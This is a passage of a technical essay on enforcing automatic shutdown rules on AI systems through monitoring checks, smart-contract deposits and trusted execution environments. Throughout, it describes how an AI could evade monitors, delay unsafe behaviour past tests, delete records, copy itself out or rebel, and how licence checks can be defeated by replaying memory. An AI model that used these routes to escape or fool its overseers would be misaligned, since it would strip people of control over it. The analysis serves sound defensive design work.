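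A collapse rule can react to a forbidden connection without conflicting with the theorem, because monitoring can confirm that the connection took place. The theorem does rule out a rule that stops every program that would ever open a forbidden connection and allows all others. Pérez-Acle recommends requiring programs to do something observable, such as publishing a signed attestation before acting. A licence that depends on regular new reports works the same way.

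The gatekeeper rarely has difficulty with ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every program he could determine was unsafe. But a program can delay unsafe behavior until the test is over, and an AI system trying to get past the gatekeeper has a reason to write one that does.

### False alarms and shared errors

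Even a trigger that a machine can check will sometimes go off by mistake. Suppose a program checks the network records every hour and wrongly reports a forbidden connection in 0.1 percent of checks. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the operator can expect about 8.8 wrongful shutdowns. If a real breach happens once in ten years, there will be about 88 false alarms for every real breach.

One way to reduce wrongful shutdowns is to use three checks and stop the accelerators only if at least two of them report a breach. If each check has a 0.001 chance of a false alarm in any hour, and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful shutdown in that hour is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³. This is about three in a million, or one wrongful shutdown every 38 years on average. Detection also improves. If each check catches 99 percent of real breaches, the chance that at least two catch a given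 breach is 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 + 0.99³, or 99.97 percent.

Shared errors quickly undo this gain. Suppose a tenth of each check's errors come from a faulty record that all three checks read. The checks will then raise false alarms together in one hour out of 10,000, and the operator can expect about 0.9 wrongful shutdowns a year, 34 times as many as before. Detection falls to 99.88 percent, so the rule misses about four times as many real breaches.

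AI judges seem to share far more than a tenth of their errors. Kota gave three language models from different companies the same evidence on 1,189 questions from the betting site Kalshi. The best single model got 82.4 percent right, and a majority vote of the three got 82.9 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have reached about 91 percent. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong 63 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

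If false alarms overlapped to a similar degree, voting would hardly help and could even make things worse. If each of the other checks had a 70 percent chance of raising a false alarm whenever one did, at least two of the three would agree on a false alarm between 6 and 11 times a year, depending on how often all three err together. A single check raises 8.8 false alarms a year.

Missing evidence caused some of the shared errors. Kota describes a question about whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of a television show. None of the ten articles the models received mentioned him as a host, so all three wrongly answered no. An AI system that deletes part of its record could mislead three judges in the same way.

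Accuracy fell to 76.1 percent when the judges read each other's reasoning before a final vote. Kota attributes this to some judges changing correct answers after reading confident judges' reasoning. When the judges agreed independently and with high confidence, they were right 97.9 percent of the time, but they agreed this way on only 47 percent of the questions. Kota would pass the rest to people. A collapse rule can't do that, so whoever writes it has to decide in advance whether the system stops or keeps running when the judges are unsure.

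Giving the three checks different evidence is better than having them all read the same log. One could use the server's records, another a device on the cable, and the third the internet provider's records. A check that sends no report should count as a vote to stop. Otherwise, an adversary could prevent the stop by silencing two of them.

An adversary can also learn how a check works and evade it every time, so the 99 percent detection rate applies only to breaches that nobody has designed to escape notice. If an AI system can reliably evade one of the three checks, the other two must both catch the breach, and detection falls to 98 percent, which is worse than with a single check that it can't evade. If it can evade two, the rule will almost never be triggered.

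## Putting the rule and its penalty on a blockchain

If at least two of the three checks in the invented example report a forbidden connection, the accelerators will stop once their licences run out. The smart contract must also take the 10 million dollars the operator deposited in it, against the operator's wishes and without help from a court or a bank. It can do so because the operator gave up control of the money when it made the deposit, and because no single computer runs the contract's code.

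### One breach, from deposit to forfeiture

The contract could follow these steps, again with invented amounts and time limits:

1. The operator sends 10 million dollars to the contract, which also stores the public keys of the three checks.
2. After a forbidden connection, someone submits a report signed by at least two checks and adds a deposit of 50,000 dollars.
3. The operator has three days to challenge the report. Nobody can withdraw either deposit during this challenge period.
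4. If no challenge arrives, anyone may ask the contract to close the case.
5. The contract returns the reporter's deposit and sends the 10 million dollars to an address for which nobody has a key. Engineers call this burning the money.

The reporter's deposit discourages false reports, because a reporter who loses a challenge forfeits it. The operator's money is burned instead of paid to somebody, so nobody profits from a wrongful forfeiture. Burning it also prevents the operator from recovering part of the penalty through a reporter's reward. If the reporter received a tenth of the money, an operator who expected to be caught could report itself from a second account and get 1 million dollars back.

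The operator must also be unable to withdraw the money between the breach and the report. The contract can require, say, 30 days' notice before a withdrawal, and the notice period must be longer than the slowest evidence takes to arrive.

A challenge is easy to settle if it concerns a signature, which the contract can verify itself. It is harder if the operator claims that a check ran its program wrongly on a month of network records, because that computation is too long for the nodes to repeat. Allen and colleagues describe a method in which the two sides each run the program and store a hash of its memory after every step. The contract requests both sides' hashes at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The contract keeps halving the disputed part until one step remains, which it runs itself to determine which side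 was wrong. A computation of a billion steps takes about 30 rounds.

Arbitrum and Optimism, which process transactions outside Ethereum's main blockchain to cut costs, already settle disputes this way. But if someone falsifies the network records, both sides will compute the same wrong answer.

The method also works badly for an AI judge. Two correct runs of the same model on different chips can give slightly different numbers because of rounding, and the contract would treat the difference as cheating. Allen and colleagues review several newer protocols that try to fix this, including one that accepts differences within calculated bounds. Comparing an address with a list doesn't have this problem, so the trigger in the example suits a blockchain better than one that needs judgement.

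### Nothing happens until someone calls the contract

Users operate a smart contract by sending it transactions. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains that a transaction names the contract, the function to run and the inputs, and can include money. The contract does nothing between transactions, so when the three days are over, the 10 million dollars stay where they are until somebody calls the function that closes the case.

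Someone therefore still has to call the contract, but anyone can do it and no decision is involved. The authoriser could run a small program that calls it. If that program failed, a reward slightly above the transaction fee would give strangers a reason to call it instead.

The contract can also enforce a reporting deadline, because each block carries a timestamp. It could require a new signed report from the checks every day and let anyone trigger the forfeiture when the latest report is more than two days old. This applies the dead man's switch to money. The rule is harsh, because a two-day fault in the reporting system would cost an innocent operator 10 million dollars.

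Every transaction on the blockchain has a fee. If the fee were 10 cents and the authoriser recorded a 10-minute licence for each of the 1,000 accelerators, the 144,000 licences a day would cost 14,400 dollars, or 30 percent of the cluster's rent. One record for the whole cluster every 10 minutes would cost 14.40 dollars a day, but the authoriser could no longer refuse a licence to an individual accelerator. Fees also rise when many people want to use the blockchain. A wealthy adversary could buy up the available space for a while to delay a report or a challenge, which is one reason to measure the challenge period in days.

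The last delay is the wait for finality, the point after which the nodes will no longer replace a block. Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, adds a block every 12 seconds, and under its consensus specification a block normally becomes final after about 13 minutes. Reversing it after that would cost attackers at least a third of the money that Ethereum's nodes have deposited.

The 13-minute wait for a record to become final hardly matters for a forfeiture that takes three days, but if the accelerators accepted only final records, a 10-minute licence would expire about three minutes before they could use it. The authoriser would have to issue longer licences or let the accelerators rely on records that might still change. The accelerators can obey a refusal as soon as it appears, however, because a mistaken stop of 13 minutes usually does less harm than 13 minutes of mistaken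 permission. That is almost enough time for the model in the example to send out a full copy of itself.

### What a contract can take away

A contract can burn a deposit, pay it back or refuse to record a licence, but it controls nothing outside the blockchain. It can't sign a licence, because every node can read the contract's data and a private key stored there would be public. So either the accelerators would have to check the blockchain's record, or a group of key holders would have to sign licences whenever the record allowed it.

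Allen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about organisations that govern themselves through smart contracts. Members' votes can directly change a program on the blockchain, but AI models run elsewhere, so "this link is broken". To repair it, the survey suggests that developers put down a deposit, which they would lose if they failed to prove that they had trained a model as the members decided. But methods for proving how a model was trained are far from ready for the largest models, and without such proof, Allen and colleagues write, the members' decisions "lack teeth".

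That finding concerns training, but stopping a model is simpler. A chip that needs a licence to run can stop the model based on the contract's record, without anyone having to prove anything about training. Enforcement then depends on the chip. If the operator can make it run regardless of the record, the contract can only burn the deposit.

A smart contract can directly control things that exist only on the blockchain. For example, some AI agents now pay for services with cryptocurrency. A suitable contract holding an agent's money can limit its daily spending and suspend its access when it spends unusually fast. Allen and colleagues compare this to the automatic trading halts on stock exchanges. All four parts of the collapse rule are then on the blockchain, including the money that the agent loses access to.

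If an agent holds the private key to an ordinary cryptocurrency account, no bank can close the account and nobody can reverse its payments. Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents" that pay for their own computing and that no single party can shut down. So a blockchain can weaken a collapse rule as well as enforce one, if it gives the agent a source of money that the rule doesn't cover.

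### Ethereum's slashing and MakerDAO's shutdown

Ethereum itself depends on an automatic penalty called slashing. Its voting nodes, called validators, each deposit a stake of at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. A validator that signs two different blocks for the same time slot, or two contradictory votes, loses part of its stake and has to leave. The two signatures prove the breach, so no oracle is needed to report it.

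The penalty grows with the number of validators that misbehave at about the same time, so an operator who carelessly runs the same key on two machines loses little, while a coordinated attack is ruinous for the attackers. Under the rules Ethereum adopted in May 2025, a slashed validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its stake, or about 0.008 ether out of 32. About 18 days later, it loses a further percentage of its stake, equal to three times the percentage of all stake that belonged to validators slashed within a period of about 36 days. If those validators held 1 percent of all stake, each loses 3 percent of its own, and if they held a third, each loses everything.

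A collapse rule could use contradictory signatures as proof. Suppose an enclave must sign one report for every hour. If it signs two contradictory reports for the same hour, the pair proves that something is wrong, and a contract can burn the deposit without outside evidence. A forbidden connection doesn't produce such a pair, so the rule in the example needs outside evidence.

The graduated penalty is harder to copy. With 1,000 accelerators, it would charge little for one faulty server and much more for a hundred. That would suit accidents in record-keeping better than the breach the rule is meant to prevent, because a model may need only one connection to copy itself.

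MakerDAO, a lending system on Ethereum that renamed itself Sky in 2024, built a shutdown mechanism. Borrowers lock up cryptocurrency as collateral and receive Dai, a token that MakerDAO tries to keep worth one dollar. In an emergency shutdown, the contracts stop new lending and fix the price of the collateral. Borrowers can take back whatever exceeds their debt, and holders of Dai can exchange it for a share of the rest. MakerDAO used a shutdown to retire the first version of its system in May 2020.

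According to MakerDAO's technical documentation, holders of its voting token, MKR, could start a shutdown by paying tokens into a special contract. Once the contract had received 50,000 MKR, a threshold that MakerDAO later raised, anyone could trigger the shutdown. The holders who paid never got their tokens back, whether or not a shutdown followed. This makes a frivolous shutdown expensive, but it also means that people who act in a real emergency lose their tokens to protect everyone else.

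MakerDAO's shutdown can be complete because the loans, the collateral and the Dai are all entries on the blockchain. People decide when to trigger the shutdown, so it is not a collapse rule. Ethereum's slashing is closer to one because the rule applies automatically once somebody submits the evidence.

### How large the deposit has to be

Suppose the operator gains g from a breach and forfeits its deposit S with probability p. The expected penalty is p × S, so a breach loses money on average only if S is greater than g/p. For a gain of 5 million dollars and a 50% chance of forfeiture, the deposit must be more than 10 million dollars. The deposit in the example is exactly 10 million, so the operator would break even on average from a breach.

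The table shows the minimum deposit for the same gain of 5 million dollars and the operator's yearly cost of locking it up if the money could otherwise earn 5 percent.

| Chance of punishment | Deposit must exceed | Yearly cost of locking it up |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | $5.6 million | $0.28 million |
| 50 percent | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| 10 percent | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| 1 percent | $500 million | $25 million |

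Renting the cluster costs about $17.5 million a year. If the chance of punishment were 1 percent, the deposit would cost more than the accelerators.

The chance of punishment is smaller than the chance that a check detects the breach, because a valid report must also reach the contract and survive the operator's challenge. If checks detect 80 percent of breaches, valid reports reach the contract in 90 percent of those cases, and 70 percent of those reports survive the challenge, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50 percent. Better detection raises this chance and also reduces the deposit that an honest operator has to lock up.

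A smaller deposit is enough if punishment also takes away the gain, for instance because the accelerators stop before the operator can profit. The deposit then only has to exceed g × (1 − p)/p, which at even odds is 5 million dollars, half as much as before.

A deposit has other weaknesses that the formula leaves out. Once the contract has burned the money, the operator has nothing more to lose, so the authoriser should refuse licences until the operator pays a new deposit. If the deposit is in ether and ether's price halves, the penalty also halves. A token tied to the dollar avoids this, but Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issue the main ones, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it. The rule would then depend on a company outside the blockchain.

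False alarms can cost more than breaches. A single check in the earlier example raised 8.8 false alarms a year. If each one burned the deposit, an honest operator would lose 88 million dollars a year. Requiring two votes out of three, with a tenth of the errors shared, would still cost about 9 million dollars a year. The rule should therefore stop the accelerators at once but delay burning the deposit, because the operator can restart an accelerator after a mistake but nobody can recover burned money. The three-day challenge period gives people time to find the faulty check.

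### Whether the loss reaches the AI

Everything so far assumes that the operator chose to break the rule. If the model opened the forbidden connection on its own, it loses nothing when the operator's deposit is forfeited, so the deposit works only as well as the operator supervises the model.

Someone who has another person act for them, such as an employer, can offer incentives, watch that person and punish disobedience. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that these methods might fail with AI agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and that act at great speed and scale.

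One response is to let the agent own the money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) describes a market in which every contract an agent accepts has a reward, a penalty and a condition that a machine can check. The agent must pass reliability tests, and the results limit the total penalties it may risk at any time. Test results count for less as they age, surprise tests can lower the limit, and an agent that hands work to another agent pays for the other's breaches. Any change to the agent's weights cancels its test results.

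Baxi proves that an agent's possible penalties never exceed its limit. This protects whoever has to pay them but doesn't limit the damage the agent can do. An agent allowed to risk $10,000 might still have access to a system where a breach costs someone else $10 million. Baxi also proves that rational agents would invest in reliability, but the proof assumes that the agents seek profit. The design excludes tasks whose success a machine can't check, so it would not cover a rule against deception.

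Would a penalty work on an AI that does care about money, or about a reward with penalties built into it? Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for enforcing legal duties on AI agents while they run, proved that in some settings no finite penalty is enough. The proof uses an agent with two options. The safe action earns nothing. The risky action earns G with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it breaks the rule and costs the agent a penalty M. The expected value of the risky action is therefore

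(1 − ε) × G − ε × M.

This is positive whenever ε is smaller than G/(G + M). For a gain of 5 million dollars and a penalty of 10 million, the agent takes any risk below one in three. Raising the penalty to 1 billion dollars lowers this threshold to about 0.5 percent, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. An agent that maximises its expected reward will therefore still break the rule occasionally if it meets small enough risks.

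Besanson claims only that such cases exist. If the designers know the smallest risk that the agent will ever face, they can calculate a penalty that deters it. But a deposit is fixed before anyone knows what opportunities the agent will find, so the argument applies well to smart contracts. The argument also assumes that any chance of a breach is unacceptable, which is reasonable for a model escaping onto the internet but too strict for a late report. Besanson proposes checking actions before they happen and blocking the forbidden ones. In his simulations, this prevented every breach when the check was exact, but errors in the check let some through.

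*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests changing what the AI wants. The paper considers an AI with goals its developers did not intend. If people would modify or shut down the AI as soon as it showed those goals, it has nothing to lose by rebelling, and a penalty can't deter it. People could give it something to lose by paying it regular wages that it forfeits if it rebels. But for an AI that values every extra dollar equally, a 50 percent chance of controlling the universe's resources is worth as much as a guaranteed half of them, and nobody can offer a wage that large.

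The proposal is therefore to train AI systems to value each additional dollar less than the last. In Forethought's example, the value of w dollars to the AI is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1. Rebellion succeeds with a probability of 50 percent, so it is worth at most 0.5 to this AI. Suppose the AI believes there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay a promised sum x. It prefers the payment if

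0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This holds for any x above 100 × ln 51, or about 393 dollars (Forethought gives 394). Spread over time, this is a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI that is 10,000 times less cautious would need 3.94 million dollars, which might still be affordable for a very capable system.

This reduces Besanson's problem without removing it. Suppose an AI with this scale of values is certain to keep w dollars if it obeys. If it breaks the rule, it gains an enormous sum with probability 1 − ε and otherwise loses everything. It breaks the rule when ε is smaller than e^(−0.01w), so it accepts a risk of up to 2 percent with 394 dollars at stake, but only about one in 22,000 with 1,000 dollars at stake. The accepted risk falls exponentially as the stake rises, whereas for an AI that maximises expected money, it falls only roughly in inverse proportion to the penalty.

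Forethought acknowledges that none of this deters an AI that is nearly certain to succeed. It is also unclear whether training would produce the right caution, because developers can only train a model on small bets, and it may act differently when the stakes are enormous. Forethought reports that in its first experiments, caution learned from small bets carried over substantially but imperfectly to very large ones. Too much caution is also a problem, because an extremely cautious AI would rather steal 10 dollars with near certainty than work for a larger payment it might not receive.

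This scheme requires the AI to believe that people will pay. A smart contract might help, because money locked in a contract is harder to withhold than money promised by a company. But Forethought points out that developers control almost everything an AI sees. The AI would have trouble telling whether the contract exists or whether its developers invented it for a test. Paying into an account that only the AI controls would also give it money that no collapse rule could take back. A contract with a spending limit would be a safer place for the wages.

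### How well AI agents break smart contracts

A smart contract is software, so it can have flaws. A thief who exploits one needs no accomplice at a bank. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* notes that the losses are often immediate and irreversible. In November 2025, according to Xiao, Killian and colleagues, an attacker stole more than 120 million dollars from the trading platform Balancer by exploiting an error in how it rounded numbers.

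AI agents have become good at attacking smart contracts. In a December 2025 study, Xiao and colleagues tested ten models in simulation on 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed, and together the models broke 207. Some of the real robberies happened after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read about them. The best models produced attacks worth 4.6 million dollars on these contracts, though two of them accounted for 92 percent of the money. Simulated revenue from these contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year.

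The agents also examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and found two new flaws, worth 3,694 dollars in all. GPT-5's search cost an average of 1.22 dollars per contract and barely made a profit. A thief independently exploited one of the flaws four days after the agents found it.

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published another benchmark, EVMbench, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent on attacks, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports lower best scores for finding and repairing flaws, at 45.6 and 41.5 percent. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that at least four of the flaws marked as severe could not be exploited in practice, but four of the benchmark's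 117 flaws would be too few to explain a doubling of the attack score.

The most recent of these benchmarks, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026), uses 541 real attacks on nine blockchains. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, scored 37.5 percent for finding flaws, 43.7 percent for exploiting them and 23.4 percent for repairing them. In 200 simulated attacks, it took 57.4 million dollars at a cost of 2.39 dollars per case. That profit overstates what the agent could have stolen without help, because it was told which function had the flaw. However, developers have since released stronger models.

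Crime figures tentatively support this. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* reported a record number of attacks on blockchain finance in April 2026, including two thefts totaling almost $600 million. Investigators inferred from the attacks' sophistication that the thieves had probably used AI, but they had no direct proof.

If a contract holds 10 million dollars, a search for flaws that costs a few dollars is worth repeating thousands of times. The searcher may be a thief, the operator, or the AI system under the rule. A contract that only holds a deposit needs no trading prices, so it avoids the price manipulation behind 23 percent of the attacks that Huang and colleagues collected. It would still need to check who may call each function and with what inputs, and mistakes in those checks caused another 35 percent. The contract's designers can run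 the same AI agents on their own code before anyone deposits money, but the repair scores suggest that they should check the agents' corrections carefully. A flaw discovered later may be permanent if nobody can change the contract.

A flaw in the withdrawal function would let the operator recover the deposit just before a breach, leaving the contract with nothing to burn. The authoriser can guard against this by renewing licences only while the full deposit is in the contract. Emptying the contract would then stop the accelerators, even if a thief did it and the operator had kept every rule.

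## What a trusted execution environment guarantees and what it leaves out

A smart contract can't hold the key to the model's weights, because every node could read the key. In the invented example, the key has to be on servers in the rented hall, and their operator has a reason to copy it. The earlier design put the key in an enclave with the program that enforces the rule.

### How the key gets into the enclave

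Suppose the 1,000 accelerators are in 125 servers of eight, and each server runs a confidential virtual machine, which is a whole virtual machine protected as an enclave. It contains the software that runs the model and the program that enforces the rule. It receives the key as follows:

1. The operator and the authoriser agree on the contents of the virtual machine, and the authoriser records their hash.
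2. The processor generates a random key for encrypting the virtual machine's memory. The host's software never gets this key.
3. The host loads the virtual machine, and the processor's security hardware computes a hash of what it loads, called the measurement. If the host changes a single byte, the measurement changes.
4. The program inside creates a new pair of keys and requests an attestation. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the new public key and a random number that the authoriser has just sent.
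5. The authoriser checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and the measurement against the recorded hash. The random number shows that the report is new.
6. If everything matches, the authoriser encrypts the key to the weights with the public key from the report and sends it. Only the program inside can decrypt it.
7. The program decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators over an encrypted connection.

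Without the public key in the report, the host could run the genuine program, forward its report to the authoriser, and collect the key to the weights itself. Intel's white paper on its confidential virtual machines, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), gives such a public key as an example of what a program might add to its report.

The measurement describes the virtual machine as it was at startup, and it stays the same if the machine downloads another program an hour later. TDX has extra registers where software inside the virtual machine can record hashes of code that it loads later, but this depends on that software recording them correctly. For a collapse rule, building a virtual machine that blocks all new code from loading is simpler.

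### Guarantees and gaps

The table sets what the hardware guarantees against what it leaves open.

| | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Consequence in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The host's software can't read the enclave's memory | Secrecy from someone who measures timing or attaches a device to the memory | The key to the weights could leak |
| Integrity | The host's software can't secretly change the program or its data | Detection of old data that a physical attacker puts back | The program could act on an outdated record |
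| Attestation | A genuine processor loaded exactly this program | That the program is correct, or that the manufacturer's keys are safe | The authoriser could give the key to a faulty program |
| Availability | Nothing | That the program keeps running | The host can stop the rule, but the model stops too |
| Stored files | Only the same program can read or edit them | That a file is the latest version | The host can undo what the program recorded |

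The guaranteed column lists what the design is meant to provide, and real processors can fall short of it. AMD (2020) asks readers of its white paper on SEV-SNP, its type of confidential virtual machine, to treat each description as a goal. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that broke SEV-SNP's guarantees using only software on the host.

AMD deliberately does not guarantee availability. The hypervisor must always be able to regain control of the server and forcibly shut down a virtual machine, or a customer could make the whole server unusable. Blockchains have roughly the opposite strengths. Allen and colleagues describe them as highly available but not confidential by default.

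A fail-closed rule still works if an enclave stops, but a pause is harder to handle. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) includes pausing and resuming a virtual machine among the powers of a hostile hypervisor. If the host pauses the virtual machine for a day, the program resumes from the same instruction with the key still in memory. The program therefore has to check its licence again before each new piece of work, using a clock that the host can't set back. TDX lets a virtual machine read the processor's time counter without interference from the hypervisor. Without a reliable clock, the program could send the authoriser a new random number and wait for a licence that contains it.

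Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program works. If the code that compares addresses has a mistake, the hardware will protect the flawed code just as it would correct code. Asad and colleagues also note that an attacker who can send harmful input to a flawed virtual machine can exploit it like any other computer.

This is a bigger problem for a collapse rule than for most uses of enclaves. A bank that runs its database in an enclave wants to keep the cloud provider out, but in the example the model runs in the same virtual machine as the program that has to stop it. If the model is an agent that can execute commands there, memory encryption doesn't stop it from interfering, and only ordinary software barriers protect the rule. The operator could reduce the risk by running the agent's tools on a different server. SEV-SNP also has privilege levels inside a virtual machine,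 so the rule could run at a higher level than everything else.

Side channels are indirect clues to a secret, such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of the processor's cache it uses. An enclave shares the cache with the host's other programs, and AMD largely leaves it to programmers to write code whose timing reveals no secrets. Google's security review of TDX 1.5 excluded attacks that use memory access patterns, though the reviewers knew of the risk. A side channel can reveal the key to the weights, but it doesn't let the host change the program's decision unless the leaked secret is a signing key.

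The authoriser also has to rely on the manufacturer's keys. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that Intel builds a secret number into each processor and keeps a copy. Intel uses this copy to work out which key the processor will use to identify itself, and issues a certificate for that key. Anyone who stole Intel's copies could therefore imitate its processors. According to Asad and colleagues, researchers used firmware flaws to extract the equivalent secret from first-generation SEV-SNP processors and could then forge reports.

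Manufacturers can repair some flaws with an update. Each report lists the firmware versions the enclave depends on, and under TDX the processor gets a new attestation key after a security update. The authoriser can then refuse reports from servers that haven't installed the update. In the example, this would stop accelerators on every server the operator was slow to update, so the authoriser would probably have to allow a few days, during which the flaw could still be exploited.

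### Rollback and monotonic counters

An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it shuts down, so it must save anything it needs later to a file on the server's disk. The program can seal this file by encrypting it with a key that the processor gives only to the same program on the same processor. The host can't read or edit a sealed file, but it can keep an old copy and later replace the current file with it. The program can't detect this rollback from the encryption alone, because the old copy is also validly sealed.

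Suppose the enclave keeps a file recording how much more computation its licence allows. The file lists a million units on Monday and none on Friday. The operator shuts down the enclave, replaces Friday's file with Monday's and restarts it. By repeating this every week, the operator would never need another licence. Petrie's chip design avoids the problem by setting the allowance to zero whenever the chip powers on.

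A monotonic counter is a number in protected hardware that can go up but never down. Each time the program saves its file, it first raises the counter, say from 7 to 8, and then writes 8 in the file. When it restarts, it compares the number in the file with the counter. If the operator has restored an older file containing a 3, the program does not run.

A power failure can make the program lock itself out even though nobody cheated. This happens if the power fails after the counter has reached 8 but before the program has saved the new file, because the latest file still contains a 7. Saving the file first avoids this, but it lets the operator cut the power before the counter rises and restore the previous file, which still matches. The last entry is then lost, and it could be the record of the forbidden connection. Raising the counter first is therefore safer for a collapse rule, as long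 as the authoriser can let the operator back in after a genuine accident.

Counters in flash memory also wear out. A counter that could be changed a million times would last 19 years if it were raised every 10 minutes, but 12 days if it were raised every second.

In the example, the enclave doesn't need a counter if it stores nothing. After every restart it would have to request the key to the weights again, and the authoriser would check its own records, which the operator can't roll back. Those records should also show how many virtual machines have the key, because the operator could start a second copy that produces the same measurement as the first and passes the same checks.

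### Why server enclaves gave up freshness

Someone with physical access can also roll back the enclave's working memory. Freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory or storage is the latest version written, protects against this. Intel's first enclaves, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), had this protection. The processor kept a version number for each small block of memory, along with a check code calculated from the data and the number. Further codes protected the version numbers, in a tree whose top was inside the processor, out of an attacker's reach. If someone put back an old block, its version number no longer matched the tree.

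To read one block, the processor might have to fetch and check several levels of this integrity tree, and programs that used a lot of protected memory could run more than five times slower. Johnson and colleagues calculated that each additional level multiplies the memory the tree can cover by eight. Going from 256 megabytes to a terabyte, 4,096 times as much, would therefore take four more levels. Intel left the tree out of the server version of SGX, which reduced the delay to the time needed for encryption.

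The trade-off between memory size and freshness may not be permanent. *SecScale* (2024) attributes early SGX's limited success to the difficulty of expanding its protected memory beyond 256 megabytes, and proposes a design with both large memory and freshness. The design replaces the single tree with many smaller ones and lets the processor use data before it has finished checking them.

Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP instead use deterministic encryption, which needs no version numbers and so no tree, however large the memory. AMD confirms in its guidance for programmers that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Intel (2026) explains in a technical paper on memory protection that each 16-byte block therefore works like an entry in a codebook. Someone who watches the memory for long enough can learn which ciphertext stands for which content.

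Suppose one such block in the example holds either "licence valid" or "licence expired". An attacker who records the traffic between processor and memory will see two ciphertexts and can tell which is which from the model's activity, without decrypting anything. When the licence expires, the attacker puts the "licence valid" ciphertext back. The processor decrypts it correctly and the model keeps running. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

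Programmers can add random data to the block, but Intel warns that adding it once just makes the codebook longer. Changing the random data with every write protects secrets better but uses extra memory. It still doesn't prevent an attacker from putting back an old block.

The host's software can't normally put back an old block, because the processor blocks or detects writes by anyone but the memory's owner. SEV-SNP keeps a table of who owns each 4-kilobyte page, and only the owner can write to it. But the hypervisor can still watch the ciphertext, and Asad and colleagues report that this made practical attacks on AMD's virtual machines possible. Newer AMD processors have an optional feature that hides the ciphertext. TDX marks each 64-byte line that belongs to a protected virtual machine. If the hypervisor overwrites the line, the mark disappears and the processor detects the change at the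 next read. If the hypervisor reads the line, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. But these checks take place inside the processor, so a device attached to the memory modules bypasses them.

TDX also has a stronger mode that stores a 28-bit check code with each line of memory. Random data would pass this check about once in 268 million attempts. But an old line with its old code always passes, and Intel lists no protection against physical replay in either mode. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that the weaker mode is the default. This may be partly because the check codes take up space that servers otherwise use to correct memory errors, which makes the memory less reliable.

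### SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Nvidia's accelerators

| Technology | What it protects | Protection of the memory | Detects old data put back through the memory bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Intel SGX | Part of an application | Encryption with an integrity tree | Yes |
| Server version of SGX | Part of an application | Deterministic encryption | No |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Deterministic encryption, with optional check codes | No |
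| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Deterministic encryption and a table of owners | No |
| Nvidia's confidential GPUs | Work sent by a confidential virtual machine | No encryption, but the memory is inside the chip package | Not applicable |

SGX suits a small program like the one that enforces the rule, because the trusted computing base can leave out the operating system. But *EnclaveX* (2026) notes that SGX was hard to develop for and worked with little existing software, while a confidential virtual machine can run ordinary applications without changes. If the program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a fault in that machine's operating system can endanger the rule.

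Intel and AMD also use different components for the security functions. AMD's processors contain a second, much smaller processor that creates the encryption keys, measures virtual machines and signs reports. In TDX, a software module signed by Intel manages the virtual machines, and an SGX enclave signs the reports. A flaw that exposes SGX's secrets can therefore also undermine attestation for TDX.

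Anyone who uses the protection in Nvidia's accelerators needs a confidential virtual machine in any case, because that protection can't operate on its own (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). The virtual machine and the accelerator agree on secret keys to encrypt what they send each other. The accelerator has its own identity key, burned in during manufacture, and signs its own attestation. It runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

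The weights have to be unencrypted in the accelerator's memory while the model runs. This memory is in the same package as the chip, and Gu and colleagues consider it hard to probe without destroying the hardware, so the weights are probably safer there than in the server's ordinary memory, which they pass through on their way to the accelerator. But an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also gets control of the accelerators.

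Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the design from patents and from messages they intercepted between the driver and the chip, because Nvidia has published few details and keeps most of the code closed. An authoriser that wanted to inspect the accelerators before relying on them would have the same difficulty.

The protection reduces speed only a little if the software is set up well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with and without it on a server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators and TDX. Language models ran 1 to 3 percent slower with suitable settings, but 30 to 40 percent slower with some standard software. Training was 10 to 13 percent slower. Both researchers work for the company Confidential.ai and may have an interest in low figures, but they also published the settings that gave the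 high ones.

Almost all the delay from a trusted execution environment comes from communication, because the accelerators calculate as fast as they do without one. Each task that the server sends to an accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test that sent 181 small tasks for each step of the model's output, each step took 2.4 times as long. Bundling the tasks into one reduced the delay to 4 percent. Training slows down more because the accelerators constantly exchange data over encrypted links.

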